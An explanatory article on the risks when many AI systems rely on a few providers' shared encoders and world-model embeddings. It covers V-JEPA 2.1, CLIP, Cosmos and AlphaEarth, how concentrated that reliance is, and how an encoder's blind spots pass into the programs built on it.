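# Shared world-model embeddings: the risks when many companies' AI systems depend on a few providers' representations

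## What is a shared world-model embedding?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained AI model produces to represent an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a few seconds of video. The model that produces embeddings, or the part of a larger model that does so, is called an encoder. Encoders are expensive to train but cheap to reuse, so a company that wants software to search documents, recognise objects or steer a robot often takes an encoder that somebody else trained and adds a smaller program of its own. When several organisations' systems depend on the same encoder, both the encoder and the embeddings it has produced are shared representations. The provider is the organisation that trains, hosts or publishes the encoder, and downstream systems are the programs that other people build on it. In a shared world-model embedding, the numbers describe the state of an environment,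 and another model uses them to predict what will happen next.

### From a street to a list of numbers

Suppose a camera photographs a street with a parked van, a cyclist, a school gate and a wet pavement. An encoder converts the pixels into a vector, which is an ordered list of, say, 1,000 numbers. The numbers represent the scene together, so no single number has to stand for the van or the wetness. A well-trained encoder usually gives similar streets nearby vectors.

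Two firms use this encoder. One runs delivery robots. Its engineers collect vectors from a few thousand streets, record whether a robot got through each one, and train a route planner on those records. The other is an insurer, whose analysts pair the same kind of vectors with past claims and train a program that returns a risk score. The simplest program either firm could train is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector *z* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: score = *w*·*z* + *b*. The firms learn different weights from different data, and neither has to change the encoder. But both start from the same *z*. If the encoder gives a dry street and an icy street the same vector, no choice of weights can give them different scores, and neither can a more complex program whose only input is the vector.

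Embedding vectors vary widely in size. Google's *Embeddings* documentation describes a paid service for developers whose text, image and video embeddings each contain 3,072 numbers by default. World models often keep one vector for each small patch of an image. The model in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses an encoder that divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and assigns 1,280 numbers to each, for a total of 327,680. That is more than twice the 150,528 colour values in the original image. An encoder rewrites an image in a form that later programs can use more easily, but it does not always compress it.

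Engineers commonly compare two embeddings by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With a good text encoder, a question about the meaning of life scores higher against one about the purpose of existence than against one about baking a cake. The comparison only works between embeddings from a single encoder, which share a coordinate system called an embedding space. Google warns customers that vectors from its older and newer embedding models are incompatible, although both models return 3,072 numbers by default. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which even retraining the same model changed the embeddings' absolute positions, though the angles between them stayed much the same.

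### Training decides what the numbers hold

The information a downstream firm can extract from an embedding depends on choices the provider made during training. V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder from Meta, illustrates this well because Meta published the effect of each choice. The basic method hides patches of a video, and the encoder embeds the patches that remain visible. A second network, the predictor, estimates embeddings for the hidden patches. Training penalises the gap between those estimates and the embeddings that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the whole video. If the encoder returned the same vector for every input, prediction would be perfect but the embeddings would be useless. Training guards against this by updating the copy slowly and keeping the penalty from adjusting it directly.

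The previous version, V-JEPA 2, applied the penalty to hidden patches only. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's embeddings to outline the objects in a scene, and it scored 22.2 out of 100 for overlap. When they extended the penalty to visible patches, the score rose to about 34, but accuracy at recognising actions in video fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. A further change to the training method brought accuracy back to 72.1%.

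The robot firm's planner needs the location of the kerb, so it would probably gain from the intermediate version. The insurer's program could lose ten points of accuracy if it needs only the gist of what people in the street are doing. The provider makes this trade-off for both companies. These are benchmark results for one video encoder, not measurements from companies' products, but the mechanism is general.

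### What makes it a world model

A world model represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes, including in response to actions such as somebody opening a door. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contrasts world models with language models, which predict what comes next in a text.

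Many current designs have two parts, an encoder and a predictor. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a research platform for testing these designs, describes both. The encoder *f* turns an observation into a state vector, *z* = *f*(observation). The predictor *p* takes that state and a proposed action *a* and estimates the next state, *p*(*z*, *a*). Feeding the estimate back into the predictor with another action gives an estimate of the state after two actions, and repeating this step predicts further ahead.

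A planner can use a world model to choose actions. With LeWM, a released world model for control from camera images, the planner encodes the current view and a picture of the goal as vectors. It runs the predictor on many sequences of five action blocks and picks the sequence whose final predicted vector is closest to the goal's vector. The robot carries out the plan, takes a new image and replans. The planner relies on the embedding space both to represent where things are and to measure progress toward the goal, so an error in the embedding space can mislead it in both ways. The planner in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) uses LeWM's encoder and predictor exactly as released, so it reuses a whole world model, though in research rather than commerce.

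A text embedding summarises a passage so that software can compare it with other passages, and in practice it isn't used to predict the result of an action. Both kinds of embedding are lists of numbers that differ in how they are trained and used, so an encoder built without a predictor can later become part of a world model. DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, was built this way. The system DINO-WM left it unchanged and trained a predictor on its embeddings, and the two together form a world model. Findings about image encoders therefore apply to world models more readily than findings about text embeddings do.

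Generated video also differs from an embedding because it is made for people to watch. In the robot-control system *PearlVLA* (2026), for example, the world model forecasts future features and a separate renderer turns them into images. The developers use the images only for visualisation and for computing rewards in training, and the robot operates without the renderer. Predicting vectors also takes far less computation than generating video, as *UniJEPA* (2026) notes, because a rollout needs only the predictor. However, a person cannot tell that a state vector is wrong by looking at it. People can inspect video, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it can look convincing while getting the physics wrong.

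Planning with latent world models does not yet work for distant targets. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) trained predictors on five unmodified visual encoders and tested them on simulated robot-arm tasks. With a planner that looked five steps ahead, the models reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Most of that shortfall came from the planning method. When the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, replaced the learned predictor, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The encoder also mattered, so a firm's choice of encoder affects some of the mistakes its robot makes. Changing the encoder while keeping the same predictor design and planner moved the usable range between five and ten steps, and DINOv2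 came first in one comparison and fourth in a harder one.

### Which systems hand over their vectors

Anyone can download V-JEPA 2.1's encoder, which returns an embedding for every patch of its input. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) had already presented its predecessor as a world model for planning robot actions. LeWM's encoder and predictor have also been released, so users can compute its embeddings too.

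The best-known commercial world models mostly return finished outputs. World Labs' World API returns a complete 3D scene (*Announcing the World API*, 2026). The company's newer model produces images, video and explicit 3D, with early access on request (*Atlas*, 2026). According to Starling Lab (2026), Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates the frames of an explorable scene one at a time as the user moves. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced access through a prototype for paying subscribers in the United States. Customers of these services can build on the scenes but cannot access the internal state behind them.

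Some models fall in between. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) lists text, images, video, audio and robot actions as outputs, but not embeddings. Because the weights (the model's learned parameters) are free to download, a capable team could still write code to extract internal vectors. The same is true of Praxis-1, which predicts video and robot actions together. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that three robot makers have been running it on a humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse machine. These companies all rely on one model of the physical world, but they share the whole model rather than a separate embedding.

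None of these providers sells a world model's state vectors as a service. The vectors Google sells by the request are embeddings of text, images, audio, video and documents.

### Three ways to share

Providers share representations by answering requests through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), releasing the model's weights, or publishing a dataset of precomputed vectors. The method they choose largely determines who controls the representations.

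| Form of sharing | Who holds the encoder | What outsiders can inspect | Who controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors through an API | The provider | The inputs they send and the vectors they get back | The provider |
| Downloadable weights | Everyone with a copy | The parameters, and the training data where the provider publishes it | Each holder for its own copy, the provider for new releases |
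| Published vectors | The provider, unless it also releases the encoder | The vectors, which they can test against known facts | The provider for new editions, each holder for saved copies |

A customer who uses an embedding model through an API depends on the provider to embed each new document or picture. When Google released an embedding model that also handles images and sound, it kept the older text-only model available but told customers that upgrading would require re-embedding all their existing data. Google's usage notice also makes users fully responsible for the resulting embeddings, even though they cannot see inside the encoder.

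A decision by Meta would not alter the copies of its V-JEPA 2.1 weights that people have already downloaded. *V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B/16 384*, posted by the Hugging Face user apiantonio, provides a repackaged copy of those weights and a numerical check against the original, so outsiders can confirm what they have. Access to a model's weights does not guarantee access to its training data, though. NVIDIA, for example, lists private datasets among the training material for Cosmos 3. Licences also differ. Runway released Praxis-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the page for one modified V-JEPA 2.1 encoder lists a non-commercial licence and attributes it to Meta's original.

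The largest example of published vectors comes from AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that summarises satellite and other measurements of the Earth's surface. Google publishes 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land and shallow water, for each year from 2017. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a total of over 1.4 trillion embeddings a year. AlphaEarth provides a representation of the physical world that many organisations can use at once, though it is not a world model in the strict sense because it does not take an action and forecast the result. The licence allows copying, and Source Cooperative hosts a copy that Google does not officially support. A user who has only the vectors cannot embed a new place or a later date, and must wait for the next edition. Google promises at least a year's notice of any change in delivery, but this is subject to the continued supply of data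 from the American and European agencies it depends on.

### Frozen use and fine-tuning

A downstream firm can use an encoder frozen, meaning exactly as supplied, and train only its own program on top. The robot firm and the insurer do this with their linear probes. A firm can also fine-tune the encoder, which means continuing to train it on the firm's own data so that the encoder's parameters change. Fine-tuning requires either the encoder's weights or a provider willing to run the extra training. A firm that has only published vectors cannot fine-tune the encoder.

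Firms that use the same frozen encoder get identical vectors for identical inputs, so they share any errors in those vectors. If a firm fine-tunes the encoder, its embeddings diverge from those of other firms, and it may fix a flaw, leave it in place or add a new one. NVIDIA argues that a general model has not been trained on data from a team's particular robot or sensors, and that closing this gap requires both the weights and a licence that permits adaptation.

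Fine-tuning often leaves much of a model unchanged. The encoder described in Hugging Face's *V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-L* is Meta's model after further training on data from four people watching a television series. Only six of its 24 blocks (successive stages of computation) differ from Meta's version, and the other 18 are bit-for-bit identical. Developers of world models can also freeze the encoder and train the predictor further on their own records of actions and outcomes, as in UniJEPA. Two systems built this way on the same encoder may make quite different forecasts from the same description of the scene.

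### The case for sharing

The plainest argument for sharing an embedding is cost. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 1.3 billion data points, and a start-up with a dozen robots could not gather a comparable amount. If one organisation pays for the training, others can spend their money on the parts specific to them. The DINO-WM researchers, for example, had to train only a predictor. Small users of text embeddings also pay very little. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* quoted $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) for its older model, with a free tier for experiments.

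A correction can also reach everyone who uses a hosted dataset at once. In November 2025, Google released a new version of the AlphaEarth vectors, with the 2017 layer recomputed using additional radar data. People who read the hosted dataset got the better layer automatically, while those who had saved their own copies kept the old one until they downloaded it again. The trade-off is that the same arrangement also lets the provider change the inputs of everyone who relies on the hosted version.

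Zhang and colleagues take the argument furthest. They suggest that world models could become shared infrastructure, a common layer that gives a university laboratory or a city agency advanced simulation without the expense of building the models, much as cloud services spare their customers from owning data centres. It is an attractive picture and mostly a forecast. They have in mind shared simulation more than shared vectors, and they acknowledge that a general-purpose world model for reliable planning in varied real settings is still a research problem. They also disclose that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google and that one of them, Fei-Fei Li, runs World Labs. (Eric Drexler's proposal for a shared machine-readable store of knowledge is a relative of the same idea.)

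No such layer serves the whole economy today. The components exist: reusable encoders, downloadable world models, vectors for sale and a published embedding of most of the planet's land. Predicting what would happen if companies came to rely on a few of them is partly extrapolation, but four risks stand out. A handful of providers could control what everyone else needs, especially since records of robots' actions and their results, unlike text, can't readily be collected from the web. An error in an encoder could pass into every program that reads its vectors, without warning to the people who run those programs. Rival systems that look independent could fail at the same time and place, such as on an icy street, leaving no working alternative. And a provider could change or withdraw the representation whenever it chose, leaving customers to pay for recomputing their stored vectors and retesting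 whatever they had built on them.

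## How far do AI systems already depend on a few providers' representations?

Many organisations already build on the same few encoders, but how heavily they depend on them is harder to establish. The available figures measure a provider's share of customer spending or its share of downloads by people and programs. These can differ greatly, since a free encoder can be the most downloaded and earn nothing. Neither figure counts the consequential decisions that depend on a provider's vectors, such as which forest to protect or which insurance claim to pay, and that number matters most for judging risk. For example, a satellite dataset with a few hundred users can influence where a government spends its conservation budget.

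### Text encoders and their download counts

The most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, is a text encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It has 22.7 million parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, looked at the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and found that this encoder had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the sample's total. The top ten models accounted for 24.8% and the top hundred for 53.4%. In May, Hugging Face's listing showed 48 million downloads for a multilingual encoder of the same type. According to Hugging Face (2026), the top 200 of the site's more than two million models account for 49.6% of all downloads.

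Download counts are weak evidence of dependence. A server that starts from scratch for every job may download the same file thousands of times a day, while a bank can download an encoder once and run it on customers' letters for years. AI World notes that some people also download a model repeatedly to raise its count, and that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 are very popular when each user is counted only once. Friedman cautions that spending on computing need not follow downloads either. An encoder this small could be the most downloaded model and still account for a trivial share of any user's hardware spending.

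Counts of derived models come closer to measuring dependence, because somebody had to change the original and publish the result. Constellation Research quotes 2026 figures from Hugging Face that list 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's models. Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or ready-to-tune form, ranks third. Many of those are Qwen models, so a ranking by publisher understates how much people have built on Qwen. But the totals mix language models with encoders, and most published models have hardly any users. About 85.6% of the models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads by August 2026, according to theCUBE Research.

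### Embeddings bought by the request

Purchases through an API are even harder to trace publicly. Google, OpenAI and Cohere sell text embeddings, but they do not routinely publish how many customers they have for them or what customers pay. At $0.15 per million tokens, the price Google has quoted for its older text model, embedding a million documents of 500 tokens each would cost $75. A hospital could build the search system for its patient records on such a purchase and spend so little that the provider would hardly show up in its accounts.

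Some researchers have tried to use software vendors' websites, job advertisements and engineering blogs to work out which providers each vendor depends on. Most vendors disclose nothing in these sources, and those that do are not a random sample. It is also hard to distinguish a product that offers a choice of three models from one that cannot run without a particular model. The resulting market shares are useful as leads to check, but too unreliable to quote as measures of concentration.

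### Image encoders inside larger models

Developers who want a language model to handle pictures, or a robot to follow instructions, often start from an image encoder trained by OpenAI, Google or Meta. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption nearby vectors. Google trained SigLIP in much the same way, but with a different loss function, and Meta's DINO models learn from images without captions. LLaVA, an early open model for conversations about images, uses CLIP. Google's PaliGemma uses SigLIP, and OpenVLA, an open model for controlling robots, combines SigLIP with DINOv2.

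One version of CLIP had 33 million downloads on Hugging Face's May listing, although its files had not changed in more than two and a half years. That number leaves out much of the reuse, because when a developer includes an encoder's weights in a larger model, downloads of that model count only towards the larger model. Its users may never learn which encoder it contains.

Satellite mapping also uses these encoders. In *Earth Embeddings as Products*, Fang, Stewart and colleagues (2026) traced seven published collections of satellite embeddings back to the models that produced them. One collection, Major TOM, offers vectors from seven models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, which Google trained on web images. A researcher who maps farmland with the SigLIP vectors depends on the same provider as a shop that uses SigLIP to search its product photos, though neither has any reason to know about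 the other. Fang and colleagues could trace the embeddings because the developers had published their methods, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether the developer of a closed multimodal model borrowed an encoder or built one.

### Nvidia's Cosmos and the robot makers

Most of the evidence about dependence on world models comes from the companies that supply them. When Nvidia launched Cosmos in January 2025, it named early adopters that included the humanoid-robot makers 1X, Agility and Figure AI, the self-driving developer Waabi, the carmaker XPENG and the ride-hailing company Uber. The list is good evidence that companies are interested in Cosmos, but not that they rely on it, because adoption can mean different things. A firm may use Cosmos to generate video for training its own robot software. Mistakes in the video could then affect how the robot behaves, but the finished robot would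 run without Cosmos. Other firms may test their software in scenes that Cosmos generates, or run the model on the machine itself. Nvidia's list did not distinguish between these uses. The three robot makers that run Runway's Praxis-1 on their own hardware are a clearer example of dependence, although they make up only a small market.

Buyers may also come to depend on a world model they never run. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs to know how the shuttle behaves in rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to find out. The most useful simulator is often the manufacturer's own, because it draws on private details of the vehicle's sensors and known failures. The agency would then rely on one company both to build the shuttle and to show that it is safe. Zhang and colleagues argue that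 procurement could go this way, but they do not count agencies already in this position.

### AlphaEarth, a published representation of the Earth's surface

AlphaEarth is the closest existing example of a representation of the physical world that many organisations share. For each 10-metre square and each year, Google publishes 64 numbers that summarise how the place changed during the year, including when a field turned green and when the farmer harvested it.

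The model computes each vector from a year of radar and optical images from the Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites. In *AlphaEarth Foundations*, Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) trained it together with a set of decoders. Each decoder takes the vector, a point in time and some details about an instrument, and is trained to reconstruct what that instrument measured at that place and time. The targets include measurements that the model does not use when it produces the published vectors, such as laser readings of vegetation height. Training also makes each vector more similar to the embedding of text about the place, taken from Wikipedia and from records of plant and animal sightings. As a result, a vector can hold information about tree height or climate as well as what a camera would record.

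Each number takes up one byte. Vectors from different years share one embedding space, so users can also compare the same place across years. According to Google's documentation, no single number has a meaning on its own. Research cited in *Earth Embeddings*, a survey of the field (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026), partly qualifies this. For recognising a particular type of land cover, between 2 and 12 of the 64 numbers were often enough to recover 98% of the accuracy.

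Google's training decisions affect every user of AlphaEarth. Google generated the published vectors with version 2.1 of the model, which is newer than the version Brown and colleagues tested. For version 2.1, engineers added about 1.7 million training sequences, many from Antarctica, and made a US Department of Agriculture crop map an extra target. They also changed how strongly training rewards agreement with American land maps. Google reports no notable effect on test scores. But a forestry agency in Indonesia could not run both versions to see what had changed in its own region, because AlphaEarth's code and weights are closed, as Fang and colleagues record.

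Users have good reason to accept this arrangement. Brown and colleagues compared AlphaEarth with other methods in 15 tests covering crops, trees, land use and surface conditions. Because ground surveys are expensive, they gave every method at most 300 labelled examples per category. AlphaEarth's errors were on average 23.9% lower than the next-best method's. The advantage fell to 10.4% with ten examples per category and to about 4% with one.

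Later results are more mixed. In American farming tasks that Stewart and colleagues review, the vectors did well when researchers trained and tested in the same area, but less well in a new one. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) describes a study of plant biomass in a river basin in which simple indices calculated from the light that satellites record beat the embeddings. In other work covered by the same review, adding satellite embeddings cut prediction errors by 13.8% to 23.3%. The embeddings are also limited by their yearly interval, and *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience* (2026) notes that modelling outbreaks would take monthly or seasonal vectors. For some of these tasks, then, a user who lost AlphaEarth could return to older methods with little loss.

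### Who uses AlphaEarth, and for which decisions

More than 50 organisations tested the vectors in the year before their release, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEarth Foundations helps map our planet in unprecedented detail* (2025). The announcement names seven users, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Stanford University. A list of users doesn't show which decisions rely on the vectors, and only a few descriptions give a purpose. Two of the ones in the table come from customers whom Google quotes in Google Maps Platform's *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations*. Another comes from *GEM-Forest*, a research project that used the vectors to map the world's forests and tree crops.

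| User | What the vectors help to map | Decision the map could inform | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Ecosystems Atlas | Ecosystems that countries had not yet mapped | Where to focus conservation | In use in 2025 | Google DeepMind |
| MapBiomas, Brazil | Changes in farming and the environment | Conservation and development strategy | Testing in 2025 | Google DeepMind |
| Forest-mapping researchers | Forests and tree crops worldwide in 2020 | Checks under the EU Deforestation Regulation | Research map, July 2026 | *GEM-Forest* |
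| Landslide researchers | Slopes at risk in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Italy | Hazard planning | Research | Stewart and colleagues |
| Woolpert, a US mapping company | Crop types | Annual assessments by state and local governments | Preview service, 2026 | Google Maps Platform |
| NGIS, a mapping company | Forestry supply chains | Where clients source their materials | Proposed use, 2026 | Google Maps Platform |

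The forest map is the clearest example of what could be at stake. The EU regulation bars certain goods, including cocoa and coffee, if they come from land cleared after the end of 2020, so a map of where forest stood in 2020 can serve as the baseline. If such a map wrongly shows an existing cocoa farm as forest, the farm's cocoa could look illegal. But the map is new, and it is not yet clear whether importers or regulators will use it. Woolpert's work is closer to an official decision, but the company's account is a customer's praise in Google's own announcement, for a service that was still in private preview. Woolpert also doesn't say how much the vectors contribute alongside its analysts and sharper satellite images.

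Users spend very little on AlphaEarth because Google licenses the annual vectors for free use and, since July 2026, has also paid the cost of transferring them from its cloud storage. Even so, AlphaEarth may already matter to decisions in conservation and land management, but nobody has published a count of the decisions that rely on it.

The newer service, Custom Satellite Embeddings, would deepen the dependence. It covers any period the customer chooses, down to five days. An organisation can save the annual vectors and keep using them, but a system that checks crops every week needs new vectors every week, and only Google can produce them. Stewart and colleagues warn that when a model and its data are closed, scientists risk "dependence on opaque and uncertain company products".

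### Meta's Mosaic and dependence inside one company

Meta has published measurements of how much its own ranking systems rely on shared embeddings, but similar measurements are missing for separate companies. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a central platform that learns embeddings of Meta's users from what they like, watch and share across its products. Ranking systems, which help decide what each person sees, use these embeddings as ready-made inputs alongside their own data. The researchers tested the embeddings in rankers on six product surfaces. In one production ranker with more than 20,000 inputs, Mosaic's embeddings were consistently in the top 2% by importance.

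Adding Mosaic's embeddings reduced the rankers' prediction error on test data by only 0.02% to 0.33%, and in live tests it raised headline metrics on three surfaces by 0.10% to 0.28%. The gains are probably small because the rankers' other inputs already hold much of the same information. A ranker relies on the embeddings when it has them, but one trained without them does almost as well. If the embeddings became unavailable before anyone could retrain the rankers, performance would probably suffer more. So the number of systems that use a representation, and even the importance they give it, can be a poor guide to how well they would work without it. The same caution applies to AlphaEarth and the text encoders, for which nobody has published comparable tests.

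Zheng and colleagues chose a fleet of specialised models over a single general one, partly because a fault could affect the whole of a general model, while engineers can isolate a fault in one specialist. They also introduce new embeddings to live traffic in stages. Meta can do this because it employs both the people who build the embeddings and the people who use them. A firm that buys embeddings from another company has much less influence over how the supplier builds and releases them. Mosaic's vectors describe people's behaviour rather than physical scenes, so the measurements are evidence about dependence in general, not about world models.

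### Why supply concentrates

Training cost, the usual explanation for dependence on a few providers, only partly explains it for satellite embeddings. In *OlmoEarth v1.3*, the non-profit research institute Ai2 puts the final training run of its latest satellite encoder at roughly $2,720 in rented computing, down from $15,060 for the first version. That sum excludes salaries, failed experiments and data preparation, but many universities could afford it. Running an encoder over the whole planet every year is harder to afford. Stewart and colleagues note that NASA's archive of Earth data alone held 178.7 petabytes in the 2025 financial year and was growing by 160 terabytes a day. Google's engineers trained versions of AlphaEarth with about 1 billion and 480 million parameters and chose the smaller one because it was cheaper to run. The Cambridge team behind Tessera, a rival set of satellite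 embeddings, did not have enough graphics processors to cover the world in advance, so it asked people to request the areas they needed (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Celebrating a year of Tessera embeddings and releasing GeoTessera 0.10*).

Data is a further bottleneck for world models. A video of a door opening shows what happened, but to learn the effect of an action, a model also needs a record of the action, such as the commands sent to a robot's motors. Zhang and colleagues call this action-labelled interaction data, which they say includes robot trajectories, logs from people operating robots remotely, and sensor streams from vehicle fleets paired with the control signals. Developers have to run machines in the real world to gather it, which favours companies that already have many machines in use. Each new deployment yields more data that can improve the model, and a better model helps sell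 the next deployment.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a policy brief and rests on reasoning rather than measured market shares. It also applies more strongly to predictors than to encoders. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then needed only 62 hours of robot data to add a predictor that responds to actions. A newcomer could apparently build a useful encoder from video alone, and a basic predictor from a modest amount of robot data. But that result came from simple tasks with robot arms. Driving in traffic or working in a crowded warehouse may require far more data, which would give companies with large fleets an advantage.

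Changing encoders means re-embedding stored data and retraining whatever reads it, which helps established encoders keep their users. This could explain why CLIP remains popular and why no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of the site's August figures. But habit would produce the same pattern, because developers copy old tutorials, accept default settings, and have little reason to look for a new encoder when an old one works well enough.

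### What pulls the other way

Leading providers can lose their position quickly. At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together held up to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Among the most downloaded models of 2025 that were less than a year old, Chinese developers had 44.2% of downloads and American developers had 27.9%. These figures cover all kinds of models, not only embedding models.

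AlphaEarth's position has weakened too. In July 2026, Stewart and colleagues found four products that offered a vector for every pixel, and only Google's AlphaEarth covered all the world's land at 10-metre resolution for every year from 2017 to 2025. In October, Ai2 published annual vectors for the whole planet at the same resolution, along with the model's weights, training data and code. In Ai2's tests against AlphaEarth and the latest Tessera model, its 128-number vectors scored highest in 20 of 27 comparisons, and a 64-number version, the same length as AlphaEarth's, scored highest in 18. The ranking is unsettled because each developer's tests have put its own model first, but for a buyer worried about dependence, it matters more that a plausible substitute exists.

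Tessera has found users despite its shortage of processors, and ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026) has brought it to researchers' attention. Madhavapeddy lists tree mapping in mountain forests, crop classification in Senegal and a benchmark of 219 floods in 65 countries. In the flood work, a linear probe with only 129 parameters outlined flooded areas well. Such a small downstream program is easy to retrain, so users who keep their labelled examples can change suppliers more easily.

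Common tools make it even easier to use more than one provider. Fang and colleagues found that providers distributed satellite embeddings in incompatible file formats through several services, and they wrote software that loads all the known products in the same way. Accuracy can also be a reason to use more than one provider. In one comparison that Stewart and colleagues cite, combining embeddings from different models beat the best single model on four of six tasks.

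Open weights protect users from a provider's later decisions, but free copies can spread an encoder further than a paid service would. A company that runs its own copy of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is free of any supplier's control, but it still shares the encoder's mistakes with thousands of others.

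## How does a flaw in a shared representation spread to the programs built on it?

A program that receives only an encoder's vector cannot use anything the encoder left out, as a short mathematical proof shows. This is the simplest way for a flaw to spread. Encoders can also pass on unwanted information, such as the colour cast from a particular hospital's staining of a tissue sample, and attackers can plant flaws in them. In each case, the damage depends partly on what other information the downstream program receives.

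### What the encoder leaves out

Let *X* be the image, *Z* the vector and *Y* the fact a program needs. Mutual information, written *I*(*Y*;*X*), measures in bits how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If the encoder computes *Z* from *X* alone, then *I*(*Y*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*;*X*) by the data-processing inequality. The downstream program computes its answer from *Z*, so by the same inequality that answer can't contain more information about *Y* than *Z* does.

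Suppose that 10% of the roads a delivery robot meets are wet, and that the encoder gives wet and dry roads the same vector. A program that reads only this vector cannot tell them apart. If it always answers "dry", it is wrong on 10% of roads. If it answers "wet" at random a fraction *q* of the time, it is wrong on 0.1(1 − *q*) + 0.9*q* = 0.1 + 0.8*q* of roads, which is never less than 10%. With ten million more labelled streets, the firm could estimate more precisely how common wet roads are, but the program still couldn't identify which ones are wet. The vector removes none of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether each road is wet, though a clear photograph might remove all of it.

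The firm can still choose which mistakes to make, so two companies with the same blind spot can make opposite errors. If mistaking a wet road for a dry one costs more than nine times as much as the reverse, the cheapest policy is to call every road wet, and the robots drive slowly everywhere. An insurer with different costs might call every road dry and report 90% accuracy while missing every wet road.

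The example is extreme, because encoders seldom give two different photographs exactly the same vector. A trace of the wetness may survive in the later decimal places, but a firm with a few thousand examples may never find it, and rounding can remove it permanently. AlphaEarth's published vectors, for instance, store each number in one byte.

### When a downstream program can escape

This limit applies only to programs whose sole input is *Z*. A robot can get the missing information by measuring wheel slip, and an insurer can look up rainfall records. A world model's prediction errors can also reveal the flaw. If a wet road and a dry road have the same vector, the model's predictor forecasts the same stopping point on both for the same braking command. On the wet road the robot overshoots that point, and the next image shows the error.

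A firm that has kept its original photographs can also address the flaw by fine-tuning the encoder to separate wet from dry. The inequality then applies to the new vectors.

Economists have begun to work out when they can safely use embeddings made by others. Some study how much faster workers take a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, when it pays more. Harder jobs may pay more and still attract fewer people, so these economists have to account for the job description, often by using its embedding. If the embedding leaves out difficulty, the estimated effect of pay will be wrong.

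Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, derives conditions under which such estimates are valid. For a linear model, the main condition is that the weights the economist needs are a combination of the weights used in the encoder's original training tasks. In simulations, the estimates centred near the true value when this condition held, but the whole distribution shifted to one side when it didn't.

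Shimizu also proposes testing the embedding by repeating the analysis with encoders trained for the same task from different random starting points. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the economist has evidence that the embedding is unsuitable. Agreement is weaker evidence that it is suitable, since encoders trained for the same task could all omit the same information. A customer of a closed encoder would usually have only one version to try.

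### Pictures that CLIP confuses

A problem similar to the wet-road case appeared in CLIP and the multimodal models (language models that also accept pictures) built on it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", pictures to which CLIP gave nearly identical vectors (cosine above 0.95) but DINOv2 gave clearly different ones (cosine below 0.6). It then tested models on 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and gave credit only if a model answered correctly for both pictures. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and only GPT-4V and Gemini, of the models tested, did better.

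The multimodal models tended to fail on the same kinds of question as CLIP. The researchers sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and compared CLIP's score on each kind with the scores of models built on it. The correlation was above 0.7 for both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. This suggests that CLIP's flaws carried over to those models, but the correlation rests on only nine data points, and some kinds of question may be hard for any model. Larger CLIP-type encoders trained on more data clearly improved on only two of the nine kinds.

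Adding a second encoder helped somewhat. When the researchers interleaved DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's in an early version of LLaVA, its score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. In the stronger LLaVA-1.5, the score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 raised the early version's score to 13.4%, but its score for following instructions dropped by 13 points.

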